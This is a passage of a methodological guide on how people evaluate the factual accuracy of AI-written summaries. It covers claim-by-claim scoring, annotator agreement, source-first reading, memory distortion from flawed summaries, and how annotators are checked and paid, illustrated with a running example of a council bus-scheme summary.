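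The 0.90 for whole systems is encouraging, but the systems were easy to tell apart. Averaged over the five kinds of data, the worst made about 2.6 errors per text, while the best two made 0.77 and 0.79. High agreement overall doesn't mean that the annotators could separate the best two.

Annotators hardly agreed on which statements were misleading. This is a serious weakness for evaluators who want to catch errors like the last sentence of the Marsby summary. A majority vote would delete most "misleading" marks, including justified ones. These evaluators could instead collect every such mark, with its explanation, and have someone who knows what the text is for decide each case.

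A high alpha can also be misleading. For encyclopedic errors in Scarecrow, alpha was 0.98, mainly because all ten workers left nearly every word unmarked. A second worker marked only 12% of the words that anyone marked as an encyclopedic error. This percentage is more informative than alpha when errors are rare.

Annotators can also disagree about an error's category. In basketball, a "double-double" means reaching ten or more in two statistics, so annotators could reasonably label a false one as a wrong number or a wrong word. Thomson and colleagues also didn't allow marks to overlap, and some annotators avoided this limit by giving a player's first name one label and the surname another. Still, the four reviewers all confirmed the listed category for 84% of the 796 errors on which the original marks had differed in some way. It makes sense to settle whether something is an error before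 discussing its type, and to combine categories that annotators keep confusing.

### When an unmarked passage means nothing

The number of marks depends heavily on who makes them. Kocmi and colleagues had two groups of ESA annotators mark the same translations. One group made 0.45 marks per segment and the other made 1.00. The new MQM annotators made 0.53, but those in the earlier MQM evaluation had made 3.37. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups of annotators. Nobody can tell from the counts alone whether the earlier group was too strict or the later ones missed most of the errors.

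A low error count is therefore weak evidence that a text is accurate. It is even weaker when only one person reads each text, because no second reader can catch what the first missed. This was the case in the study by Thellmann and colleagues, where a single professional translator handled each language.

Evaluators can better distinguish correct sentences from unchecked ones by requiring a verdict on every sentence. For the Marsby summary, an annotator would have to record "supported" or "not supported" four times and paste in the evidence for each supported sentence, as Liu and colleagues' workers did. This takes longer than marking only the errors, but it prevents annotators from submitting a blank page without having opened the notice.

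## Splitting the text into claims and judging each one

In claim-by-claim judgment, annotators record a verdict on every part of a text, including the parts that are correct. Someone first splits the text into units, such as clauses or short statements, and annotators then decide whether the source supports each one. The result is a simple share:

**claim-level score** = supported units / all units

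A summary with 9 of its 12 clauses supported scores 9/12, or 75%. An evaluator could split the original Marsby summary into seven claims:

| Claim | Does the notice support it? |
|---|---|
| The scheme cost £210,000 | Yes |
| It ran for six months | Yes |
| Young people made 58,000 trips | No |
| They made 40,000 in the same months last year | Yes |
| The scheme reduced traffic outside schools | No |
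| Ridership is up since travel became free | Yes |
| The council will decide in November whether to continue | Yes |

The summary scores 5/7, or 71%. The grammatical slip doesn't affect the score. The last two claims both pass even though the sentence they come from is misleading, which is a weakness of the method.

### Clause judgments and whole-summary ratings

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of about 150 words or more. Only 44 reported any human evaluation of such summaries. In 37 of those, annotators judged each summary as a whole, and in six they judged smaller units.

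The researchers then tried both methods on the same 120 summaries, some written by people and some by models. The sources were science fiction stories of about 5,200 words and medical papers of about 3,100 words. In the whole-summary version, three annotators rated how faithful each summary was, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a short Likert scale for the medical papers. In the clause-by-clause version, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks. Three annotators saw each clause highlighted within the summary and judged, yes or no, whether the source supported it.

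The table shows the average standard deviation between the three annotators' scores for the same summary, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale.

| Source of the summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, with less copying allowed | 11.7 | 9.3 |

For the last row, the researchers stopped the models from copying long runs of words from the paper. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but clause judgments gave narrower margins of error for the same number of summaries.

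Part of the improvement comes from averaging many yes-or-no answers, since the average varies less than a single rating even if the answers are random guesses. If annotators tossed a coin for each of 20 clauses, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 11 points, compared with 18.5 for whole-summary ratings of the stories. Agreement on individual clauses is therefore better evidence that the annotators were doing more than guessing. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more annotators, was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the medical papers. Some of the gap in spread may also come from the choice of annotators, because different people did the two versions of the task, and a smaller spread doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

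### Judging only some of the clauses

Judging every clause of a long text takes a lot of work. Krishna and colleagues used their existing data to estimate what would happen if each annotator judged a different random half of each summary's clauses. The scores from half the clauses had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the scores from all of them. Ignoring ties, this means the two sets of scores put about 89% to 95% of summary pairs in the same order.

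The correlation is somewhat inflated because the half is part of the whole it is compared with. The standard deviation between annotators also rose by 30–40%. For the medical papers, judging 30% or fewer of the clauses gave more variable scores than rating the whole summary.

Sampling worked as well as it did partly because the models of the time made many errors, as the researchers acknowledged. Suppose a newer model's summary has 20 clauses and only two are wrong. An annotator who judges ten at random has a 10/20 chance of not drawing the first error and then a 9/19 chance of not drawing the second:

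10/20 × 9/19 ≈ 0.24

In 24% of cases, the annotator sees neither error and the summary gets a perfect score. If six clauses were wrong, the chance of seeing none of them would be below 1%.

The sample is still useful for estimating a system's average error rate, because scores that are too high and too low balance out over many summaries. It can't show that a particular summary is safe to publish. Giving three annotators different random halves cuts the chance that nobody sees either error to about 1%, but this takes 30 judgments, while one person could judge every clause with 20.

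### How people checked biographies for FActScore

Evaluators split summaries into small units long before chat assistants existed. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, evaluators compare several human-written summaries of the same material and list the pieces of content in them. Pieces that appear in more of the summaries get higher weights, and a new summary scores well if it includes the highly weighted pieces. The method measures whether a summary selects the important content. Later researchers kept the small units but checked whether each one was supported.

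The best-known version is *FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from famous to obscure. InstructGPT, a language model, split every sentence into **atomic facts**, short statements that each convey one piece of information. For example, "Bridget Moynahan is an American actress, model and producer" becomes four facts. Human annotators then revised the list, splitting the model's facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

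A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour qualification test, compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The irrelevant label covered facts about the wrong person and details that depended on an earlier false statement. For instance, if an actor never appeared in a show, the show's existence is irrelevant. Irrelevant facts lowered the score just as unsupported ones did.

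The average biography contained 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to annotate. Annotating three biographies took about 25 minutes, according to O'Connor's lecture slides *Factuality* (2025). That is around 15 seconds per fact, which is feasible when one Wikipedia page covers most of the facts but far too little for a report with a hundred different sources.

Two people labelled 10% of the biographies, and they agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that 21% were plain mistakes, while about 70% concerned debatable facts, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced a single music video. Biographies are an easy case for this method, and annotators would probably disagree more about claims in a policy report.

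By these labels, 57.5% of the facts from InstructGPT were unsupported or irrelevant, compared with 41.7% from ChatGPT and 28.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These figures are out of date, and O'Connor notes that scores have become much higher. The figures also depend on Wikipedia's coverage. The researchers searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people and found that three were true.

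### Where one claim ends and the next begins

Nobody has a precise definition of a single piece of information. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites an average of 20.2 claims per biography with one splitting method and 32.9 with another. It also gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one claim or three. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0% as one claim and 67% as three. Two evaluations can therefore give the same text different scores even if their annotators agree on what is true.

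Models that split text into claims can also add claims that the text doesn't make. In *FIZZ* (2024), a model split a summary sentence about the size of a mass that had risen above sea level and included the fact "The mass is a noun". The researchers used a second model to remove facts that didn't follow from the summary. People can also check the split. Under the guidelines in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), annotators judge whether each claim is complete, whether the claims together cover the whole meaning of the sentence, and whether any of them repeat each other.

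More seriously, a claim can change meaning when it loses its context. The Marsby notice says that trips rose by 9,000 on the two routes to the new school. A summary that repeated this would be correct, but an evaluator might split it into "Trips rose by 9,000" and "Two routes serve the new school". Read alone, the first claim is false, because the total rise was 8,000. Other claims become impossible to check. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't identify the film.

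Putting the context back into a claim can make one wrong detail count against the whole claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is judged as a single claim, a wrong year makes all of it count as false. *TriQua* keeps the population as the core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. The verifier sees all three parts together but can mark each one separately, so a wrong year makes only one of the three count as false.

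Adding context to claims can also lead to double counting. If a biography says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, the claim about each trophy needs the club's name as context. The club then counts twice unless the evaluator removes the duplicate, as *TriQua* does. *DnDScore* (2024) also found that claims overlapped more when their context was restored. Removing duplicates changed most of its scores by less than two percent, and one method's by almost four percent.

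In a test on 157 ChatGPT biographies, *TriQua*'s automatic scores, using its main model, differed from scores based on human labels by 8.2 points on average. Two earlier splitting methods were off by 8.5 and 9.0 points, so the gain is small. A simpler remedy for human annotation is to highlight each clause in place, as Krishna and colleagues did, so that annotators can read the sentences around it.

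Evaluators shouldn't turn every sentence into a claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) filters out content that nobody can verify, such as hypothetical examples, because counting it as unsupported would unfairly penalize the model. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) stops when a sentence contains no verifiable claim or can't be rewritten to stand alone. Evaluators should publish how many sentences they exclude, as they should for claims that nobody can check.

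### True claims that combine into a false account

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave models passages from Wikipedia and asked for biographies of people who shared a name with several others. One biography of "Dick Hanley" combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure. Every fact had support on one of the two men's pages, so the biography scored 100%, but it described a person who never existed.

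Three human annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. First, they accepted a fact if the page of anyone with the subject's name supported it. Then they grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, and checked each group against a single person's page.

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
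| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu under the first method but lower under the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully but was worse at telling the people apart. They chose the names to provoke this error, and newer models may make it less often. Models could also confuse two companies or drug trials with similar names.

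Grouping facts by person doesn't help when the error lies in how the facts are connected. In an example from Chiang and Lee, a text says that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't explain the other. An evaluator can deal with this by making the connection a separate claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has a step for identifying such relationships before splitting a sentence, followed by a check that the claims preserve them.

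Often, though, no single word expresses the connection. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of TV episodes and works of literature and had a model retell the same events in the wrong order. In one example, a man's violence led to a breakup, and the woman then went out with someone else. The altered version put the outing first, so it seemed to have provoked the violence. Human checkers confirmed that almost all of the altered summaries they sampled differed in meaning from the originals.

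The researchers measured how often an automatic method gave a correct summary a higher score than an altered one, where guessing would give 50%. Checking atomic facts with GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5%. A method that also compared the order of events scored 65.3%, barely better than the 64.2% the same model scored when it rated each summary as a whole, without splitting the text.

The study didn't test people on this task, and stronger models might do better. Still, annotators who see claims only as a list can't notice a misleading order. They should read the full text and, after judging the claims, answer a separate question about whether it gives a false impression overall. In the Marsby summary, they could then object to "With ridership up since travel became free", even though both claims in that sentence passed.

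### Trivial claims and vital ones

Adding statements that are almost certain to be true can raise a text's score. If the Marsby summary also mentioned that Marsby is a town, has buses and has a council, its score would rise from 5/7 (71%) to 8/10 (80%), even though it would still contain the same two false claims. *Core* (2024) notes that a score like this can be inflated by adding vague or obvious facts, or by repeating facts that are likely to be correct. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct.

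A claim-level score counts a wrong answer to the user's question the same as a wrong background detail, even when the output has no padding. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a model answer 6,733 questions and then changed the most important information in each answer. For example, "Apache" became "Sioux" in an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to. These changes lowered the automatic FActScore by only about 5–7%, and leaving out the key information hardly changed the score.

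The formula would predict this small drop. For questions with a single correct answer, responses contained about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers the score by about 4.5 percentage points. Wanner and colleagues used a language model to label claims as vital, okay or less important, and calculated a separate score for the vital ones. Each response had about four vital claims, so one false vital claim would lower that score by more than 20 points. They also flagged any response with at least one unsupported vital claim, which is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer.

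*MAD-Fact* (2025) uses the idea behind the Pyramid method. Several models answer the same question, and a claim gets more weight if more of them mention it. But a fact can be important even if few models mention it. If every model wrote about Marsby's rising ridership and none mentioned the new school, the school would get no weight, even though it is the most important fact in the notice. Krishna and colleagues also note that importance varies between subjects and readers. For a summary that will inform a decision, someone who knows about the decision should label the vital claims before annotators start, because people may be tempted to call an error minor once they have seen who made it.

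### Short answers, long answers and precision

The claim-level score measures precision, so it covers only what the text says. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she regained her place in the line of succession and became queen. A system can also keep its score high by writing less or refusing difficult questions. In the same study, two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40% by automatic estimate. Alpaca averaged 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46, so Vicuna's biographies contained far more facts of both kinds, true and false. The researchers recommend publishing the average number of facts and the refusal rate alongside the score.

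One way to discourage very short answers is to set a target number of facts. Recall is then the number of supported claims divided by the target, up to 100%, and F1 combines it with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a target of 20 supported claims, an answer with five claims, all supported, has 100% precision but 25% recall, for an F1 of 40%. An answer with 18 of 20 claims supported has 90% precision, recall and F1. However, the target is arbitrary, and any true fact counts towards it, even a dull one.

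*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead took a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents. An AI judge rated each fact's relevance to the question and importance to the topic, and highly rated facts counted more toward recall. This brings the method closer to using a list of required facts written by people.

They also found that writing more was an inefficient way to improve coverage. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list, and GPT-4o-mini made about five. With all facts weighted equally, Gemini covered 44.4% of the list and GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6%, but Gemini's precision was 28.6%, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the failed claims were merely absent from the retrieved documents, so these precision figures don't measure the share of claims that were true.

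Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking GPT-4o for texts of 100 to 500 words on the same subjects. They checked the claims against Wikipedia and then Google results, using an automatic system that had agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample of facts. In biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of things such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

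One possible explanation for the decline was that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put a false statement into the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. Precision fell less when the model moved between several topics than when it kept writing about one, which suggests the model was running out of facts it had learned well. A summary of a long document may not show the same decline, since the model can keep drawing facts from the source.

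The drop from 94.5% to 90.5% means that the share of false claims rose by almost three quarters, from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one. Evaluators should therefore ask all systems for texts of similar length, or at least publish the number of false claims per text next to the percentage.

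## Getting annotators to read the source and the whole text

An annotator given a list of the seven claims in the Marsby summary can mark them all as supported without opening the notice. Evaluators can design the task so that skipping the source is harder, slower or easier to detect. Annotators can get round any one of these measures, so it makes sense to combine several.

### Reading the source first

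Protocols can show annotators the source before the output. An annotator who has just read the Marsby notice knows that the whole increase came on two routes to a new school, and will probably object to "With ridership up since travel became free". If annotators read the summary first, they look for a rise in ridership in the notice, find one and move on.

An output can also influence people who think they are ignoring it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They were mostly sceptical of the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them above the reviews. The participants weren't looking for errors, so this is only weak evidence about annotators. But a warning to distrust AI text may do little for people who already distrust it and don't notice its influence.

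Judging clarity requires the opposite order, so Rashkin and colleagues showed annotators the output first. An evaluator who needs both judgments can assign them to different annotators.

Annotators can bypass a source-first design by scrolling to the bottom and clicking "next". Locking the page for a few minutes makes them wait but doesn't ensure that they read the source.

### Keeping the source open

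If annotators read the source first and then work from memory, a misleading output can distort what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an AI-generated summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary remembered the event less accurately than those who read an accurate one.

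SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the car in the video approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. One to two days later, 328 participants read a summary and answered twelve questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers had edited some summaries to name the wrong sign. Among people whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% answered the question about it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. Participants still remembered some of the video, since 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the effect was the same whether people believed an AI or a person had written the summary.

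The gap between the groups overstates the harm, because the accurate summary also reminded its readers of the right answer. The original was also a video, whereas annotators usually work with text. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) used a written original. In that study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report distorted their memory of the incident. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, reports that actively reviewing the report gave partial protection.

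An annotator who read the Marsby notice yesterday and sees "58,000 trips" in the summary today may therefore remember reading 58,000 in the notice. The interface should keep the source next to the output, and the instructions should tell annotators to check every fact against the source, even those they feel sure of. Reading the source and judging the output in one sitting also helps. Annotators may still leave the source open without looking at it.

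### Highlighting the relevant sentences

Reading a whole source takes a long time, so evaluators may want to highlight the sentences that bear on each claim. Krishna and colleagues tested whether this helps people find errors. They took human-written summaries of long science fiction stories and altered 50 clauses by swapping names or adding negations. They also adjusted the surrounding text so that the summary didn't contradict itself. Annotators judged these clauses and 50 unaltered ones either with no highlights in the story, with highlights chosen by a program, or with highlights chosen by the researchers. The program was the best of eight they had compared, and its top three sentences included the right one 61% of the time.

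| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by the program | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Even perfect highlights didn't improve annotators' accuracy or agreement. They made the first five clauses of a summary much faster to judge, but the advantage disappeared as annotators got to know the story. With only 100 clauses and accuracy already above 90%, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

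The test also favoured highlighting. When someone has swapped a name, the annotator can see the change immediately by reading the original sentence in the story, but an invented statement has no original sentence to highlight. For the claim that free travel reduced traffic, a program could only highlight something irrelevant or nothing at all, and the annotator would still have to search the entire notice. For "ridership is up", it would probably highlight the sentence giving 48,000 and 40,000 trips, which supports the claim, and skip the one about the school routes.

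Krishna and colleagues also questioned five annotators who had used highlights on model-written summaries. Three said the highlights were not enough to judge from, and two said they were sometimes enough for the stories. Almost all said they needed to read the entire source, partly to work out whom a pronoun referred to. One first tried skimming but found it easier to read everything. The highlights were most useful when a summary was mostly correct and copied its wording closely from the source.

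Nearly all of these annotators also searched the source for keywords. This works well for names, but less well for emotions or anything the source might express in other words, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a claim is unsupported. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling annotators to read the whole source and not to rely only on highlights, which could bias their judgments.

### When the source is a whole book

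Some sources are too long for annotators to read just for an evaluation. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated summaries of 26 novels and other works of fiction. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, which takes more than six hours to read at 240 words a minute. The researchers recruited 14 people who said they had already read recent books for pleasure, and chose the 26 books from their lists. They used only books published in 2023 or 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the books or summaries of them in training.

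Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. An annotator labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason and quoted evidence where possible. The interface included the full text of the book. One person judged all five summaries of a book, which took about 11 hours and paid $200. The total cost was $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. Even though the annotators knew the books, they spent an average of more than five minutes per claim, including time spent writing general comments.

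The researchers analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims in detail. The book directly contradicted about 37% of them, but about 50% required indirect reasoning to reject. In one summary, a character's mother discovers the theft of her daughter's manuscript and confronts the thief. The annotator rejected this claim because no confrontation takes place. No single passage proves that, so a reader has to know the whole book.

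Knowing the whole book also let annotators notice what the summaries left out. Their comments mentioned omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful of the five models, and in 65% to 85% of the other models' summaries. They also complained of events in the wrong order in at least a third of each model's summaries. These percentages describe models from early 2024, but omissions and ordering errors in newer models' summaries would be just as hard to see for someone who had read only a few passages of the book.

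An evaluator can apply this approach to other long documents by hiring people who already know them, such as lawyers who have worked with a particular ruling. However, these people may judge from memory or add outside knowledge. One *FABLES* annotator knew that a novel was the second in its series, which the book doesn't state, and so rejected a claim that it was the first. The book didn't support that claim anyway, but the annotator might have accepted a true claim that the book didn't support either, such as that the novel was the second.

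### Several outputs for one source

Kim and colleagues gave one person all the outputs for a source, which reduces the total reading time. If a source takes 21 minutes to read and five people each judge one summary of it, they spend 105 minutes reading the source, while one person judging all five summaries spends 21. The times in Krishna and colleagues' experiment suggest that annotators also get faster as they learn where to find things.

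Having one annotator judge all five summaries also makes comparisons between systems fairer, since a strict annotator is strict with all of them. But if the annotator misreads a passage of the source, the mistake can affect all five judgments. A false detail in the first summary could also distort the annotator's memory of the source before they judge the second. Kim and colleagues showed the summaries in random order, which stops such effects from always favouring the same system.

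Tired annotators can skip the reading by copying earlier verdicts. If the first summary correctly gives 48,000 trips, they may approve a similar sentence in the fourth without noticing that it says 58,000. Requiring annotators to check the source again for every verdict limits this, but uses up some of the time saved.

### Single sentences and whole documents

Annotators also need to read enough of the output. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that a Chinese-to-English translation system had matched professional translators on news articles, based on crowdworkers who scored sentences one at a time. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations, both as single sentences and as whole articles averaging about eight sentences.

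Four translators saw the Chinese source with two translations and chose the one that better expressed the source's meaning. Four others saw only the translations and chose the one in better English. The table shows how often they preferred the human translation, excluding ties.

| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which better expresses the meaning? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
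| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When the translators judged meaning in single sentences, they had no statistically significant preference, which is consistent with the earlier claim of parity. When they judged it in whole articles, they preferred the human translation. The judgments of English shifted less, and that shift could be due to chance.

Some of the machine's errors were visible only to someone who read more than one sentence. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of the "WeChat" sentences has little reason to object, but someone who reads the whole article may wonder whether it is about three different apps.

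The translators often disagreed, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. The system also translated each sentence without seeing the others, so it was especially prone to inconsistency. Current models can process a whole article at once and may make fewer such errors, but long outputs can still contradict themselves. If a report gives 48,000 trips on page 2 and 58,000 on page 30, annotators who each see a single page can't notice the conflict.

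Annotators who are given thirty pages at once may skim. *FALTE* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) presents an annotation tool that shows the output one paragraph at a time. Annotators mark the errors in a paragraph, then press a button to confirm that there are no more. Earlier paragraphs stay visible above the current one, and annotators can go back and change their marks. Pointing at a name highlights its other appearances, which makes it easier to spot inconsistencies, such as a character's job changing or a character dying twice.

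The design draws on crowdsourcing research that found people pay more attention to every part of a text when it appears gradually. In one study with the tool, 12 crowdworkers marked problems of coherence and language in 160 summaries of books and films, which averaged 480 words. Three workers annotated each summary, and each made about 20 marks per summary. They rarely marked sound text but tended to miss errors. Goyal and colleagues didn't compare gradual display with showing the whole summary at once, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

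This method shows annotators every paragraph of the output, but it doesn't make them read the source. They can also keep pressing the button without reading. Recording the time spent on each paragraph would reveal the most obvious cases. Annotators should then see the complete text again before answering questions about their overall impression of it.

### Comprehension questions and attention checks

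Evaluators can ask annotators questions about the source before showing them the output. For the Marsby notice, "How much did the scheme cost?" is a poor question because an annotator can search for a pound sign. Trips rose on two of the town's routes and fell in total on the other eleven, so a better question is whether the other eleven gained trips overall. To answer it, an annotator has to read the sentence about those routes and think about it. Asking whether trips rose on most of the town's routes would be less careful, because a fall in the total doesn't prove that trips fell on most of the eleven.

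Questions like these each test whether an annotator understood one part of the source. Someone can answer three of them without reading the rest, so the questions should cover the beginning, middle and end. Annotators can also paste the source and the questions into a chatbot. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence that an annotator didn't read the source than a correct answer is that they did.

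Researchers can also mix items with known answers into the task. In *QAScore* (2022), crowdworkers judged 20 questions about a passage, including nine for quality control. People who passed these checks usually took longer than those who failed. Läubli and colleagues made some translations nonsensical by shuffling all the words except the first and last 10%, so that a glance at the opening and ending wouldn't reveal the problem. One translator did badly on the shuffled articles, so the researchers excluded that person's judgments and hired a replacement.

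Even this careful check doesn't show whether annotators opened the source, because anyone who reads the output will notice scrambled words. To test source reading, the check needs an error that annotators can find only by comparing the output with the source, such as one wrong figure in a fluent sentence.

### Quotations as proof

If annotators must quote a relevant passage with each verdict, they have to find one, and others can review their reasoning. Liu and colleagues required a quotation when annotators judged that a cited page supported a claim. In *FABLES*, annotators supplied evidence for 3,051 of the 3,158 claims (about 97%).

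The *FABLES* annotators found it hardest to choose quotations for broad claims. One gave the example of a claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", which was easy to judge after reading the book but hard to prove with any one passage. Others said they could have quoted 20 or 30 passages for a general claim, or that a claim about style would require quoting the entire book. Evaluators should let annotators cite several passages or explain in a sentence why no short quotation is enough.

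A genuine quotation can also omit context needed to judge a claim. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the annotators' quotations and asked it to judge claims about seven of the books. Its F1 for recognising faithful claims was 0.68, compared with 0.93 when it had as much of the book as fit in its context window. People may need less context than that model did, but anyone who reviews annotators' verdicts should have the source as well as the quotations.

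When annotators must quote the source, the easiest way to cheat is to search for a word from the claim and paste in the first sentence that contains it. A reviewer can catch this by reading a sample of the quotations. If only "supported" verdicts require a quotation, "not supported" becomes the quickest answer. Hurried workers already often mark correct information as an error, as Schmidtová and colleagues found in their hotel study. Annotators who choose "not supported" should therefore have to quote the closest passage they found or list the words they searched for.

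### Measuring working time

Time records can show that an annotator worked too fast to have read the material, but platforms' own timers are unreliable. Karpinska and colleagues found this when they measured the gaps between submissions instead. In *TurkScanner* (2019), Mechanical Turk workers chose which of several measurements best matched the time they had spent on a task. They picked the total elapsed time for only half of about 7,600 task records.

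The gaps are harder to interpret when one person judges several outputs for the same source. Suppose an annotator reads a source in 21 minutes and then spends 10 minutes on each of five summaries. The first gap is 31 minutes and the other four are 10 minutes each, so a minimum of 15 minutes per summary would wrongly flag the last four. The total is more useful, because 71 minutes is enough time to read everything once. Someone who finishes all five in 20 minutes can't have read the source and the summaries at a normal pace.

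Honest annotators also differ widely in how long they take. In *FABLES*, people spent an average of 11 hours on a book, with a standard deviation of more than six hours, so an unusually slow or fast time is a reason to check someone's work but doesn't prove that the work is poor.

A long gap doesn't prove careful reading, since people take breaks. If workers know there is a minimum time, some may just wait. The questionnaire in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) asked workers how required response times affected them, and listed doing other things to stretch the time as one possible answer. It is better to record times without showing a countdown, and to compare them with the quotations and the answers to the checks.

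### Asking for the overall rating last

If an evaluation includes an overall score, annotators should give it after checking the facts, so that any errors they find can affect it. A person who starts by giving the Marsby summary 4 out of 5 has formed that opinion from its style, and may then be reluctant to find three serious errors in it.

The evidence for having annotators mark errors before they score is indirect. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers' scores matched the errors more closely when the workers had also searched for errors. Error Span Annotation, which asks for the score after the marks, works well. Neither study isolated the effect of the order.

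The order of rating and checking also matters when reading other people's results. Liu and colleagues' workers rated the usefulness of each answer before they checked its citations, which may partly explain why the search assistant with the worst citations was rated most useful. Such first impressions are useful for predicting what ordinary users will think, but it is cleaner to collect them from a separate group who never see the source.

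Annotators can still decide on a score early and enter it at the end. Displaying their error marks beside the rating scale makes this harder, and the form can include a prompt for a short explanation when they give a high score to a text with a major error.

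## Choosing, training and paying annotators

An annotator may need to know the subject, read closely and apply the annotation rules, and someone good at one of these can be bad at the others. A transport economist would know that a new school can increase bus ridership, but might skim the Marsby notice and miss the wrong trip figure. A proofreader would catch the figure but might not question why ridership rose. Either could notice a problem and still not know whether it counts as an error under the instructions.

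Subject knowledge alone doesn't make judgments consistent. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), crowdworkers with biomedical expertise agreed with each other about medical claims no more than lay crowdworkers did (kappas of 0.22 and 0.24). The experts may have disagreed partly because they saw more complications, so their low agreement doesn't show that they were less accurate.

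Close reading seems to matter more when the task is to compare a text with its source. Before their main experiments, Krishna and colleagues gave candidates story summaries with planted errors and asked for yes-or-no judgments. The stories required no specialist knowledge. Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "Masters" status were right 62% of the time (kappa 0.15), while Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time (kappa 0.71).

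For a council notice or a news article, it makes sense to look for careful readers first. A summary of a clinical trial may also need a clinician, who can tell whether an inference is sound and how much harm an error could do. If clinicians are expensive, other annotators can check the figures and quotations and send the clinician only the doubtful cases.

### Professional translators and crowdworkers

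In comparisons of experts and crowdworkers, the two groups often do different tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether the people or the method caused the difference in results. Freitag and colleagues partly separated the two by collecting three new sets of judgments on translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Crowdworkers scored each segment from 0 to 6, professional translators used the same scale, and other professional translators marked errors under the MQM scheme. All three groups could see the whole document.

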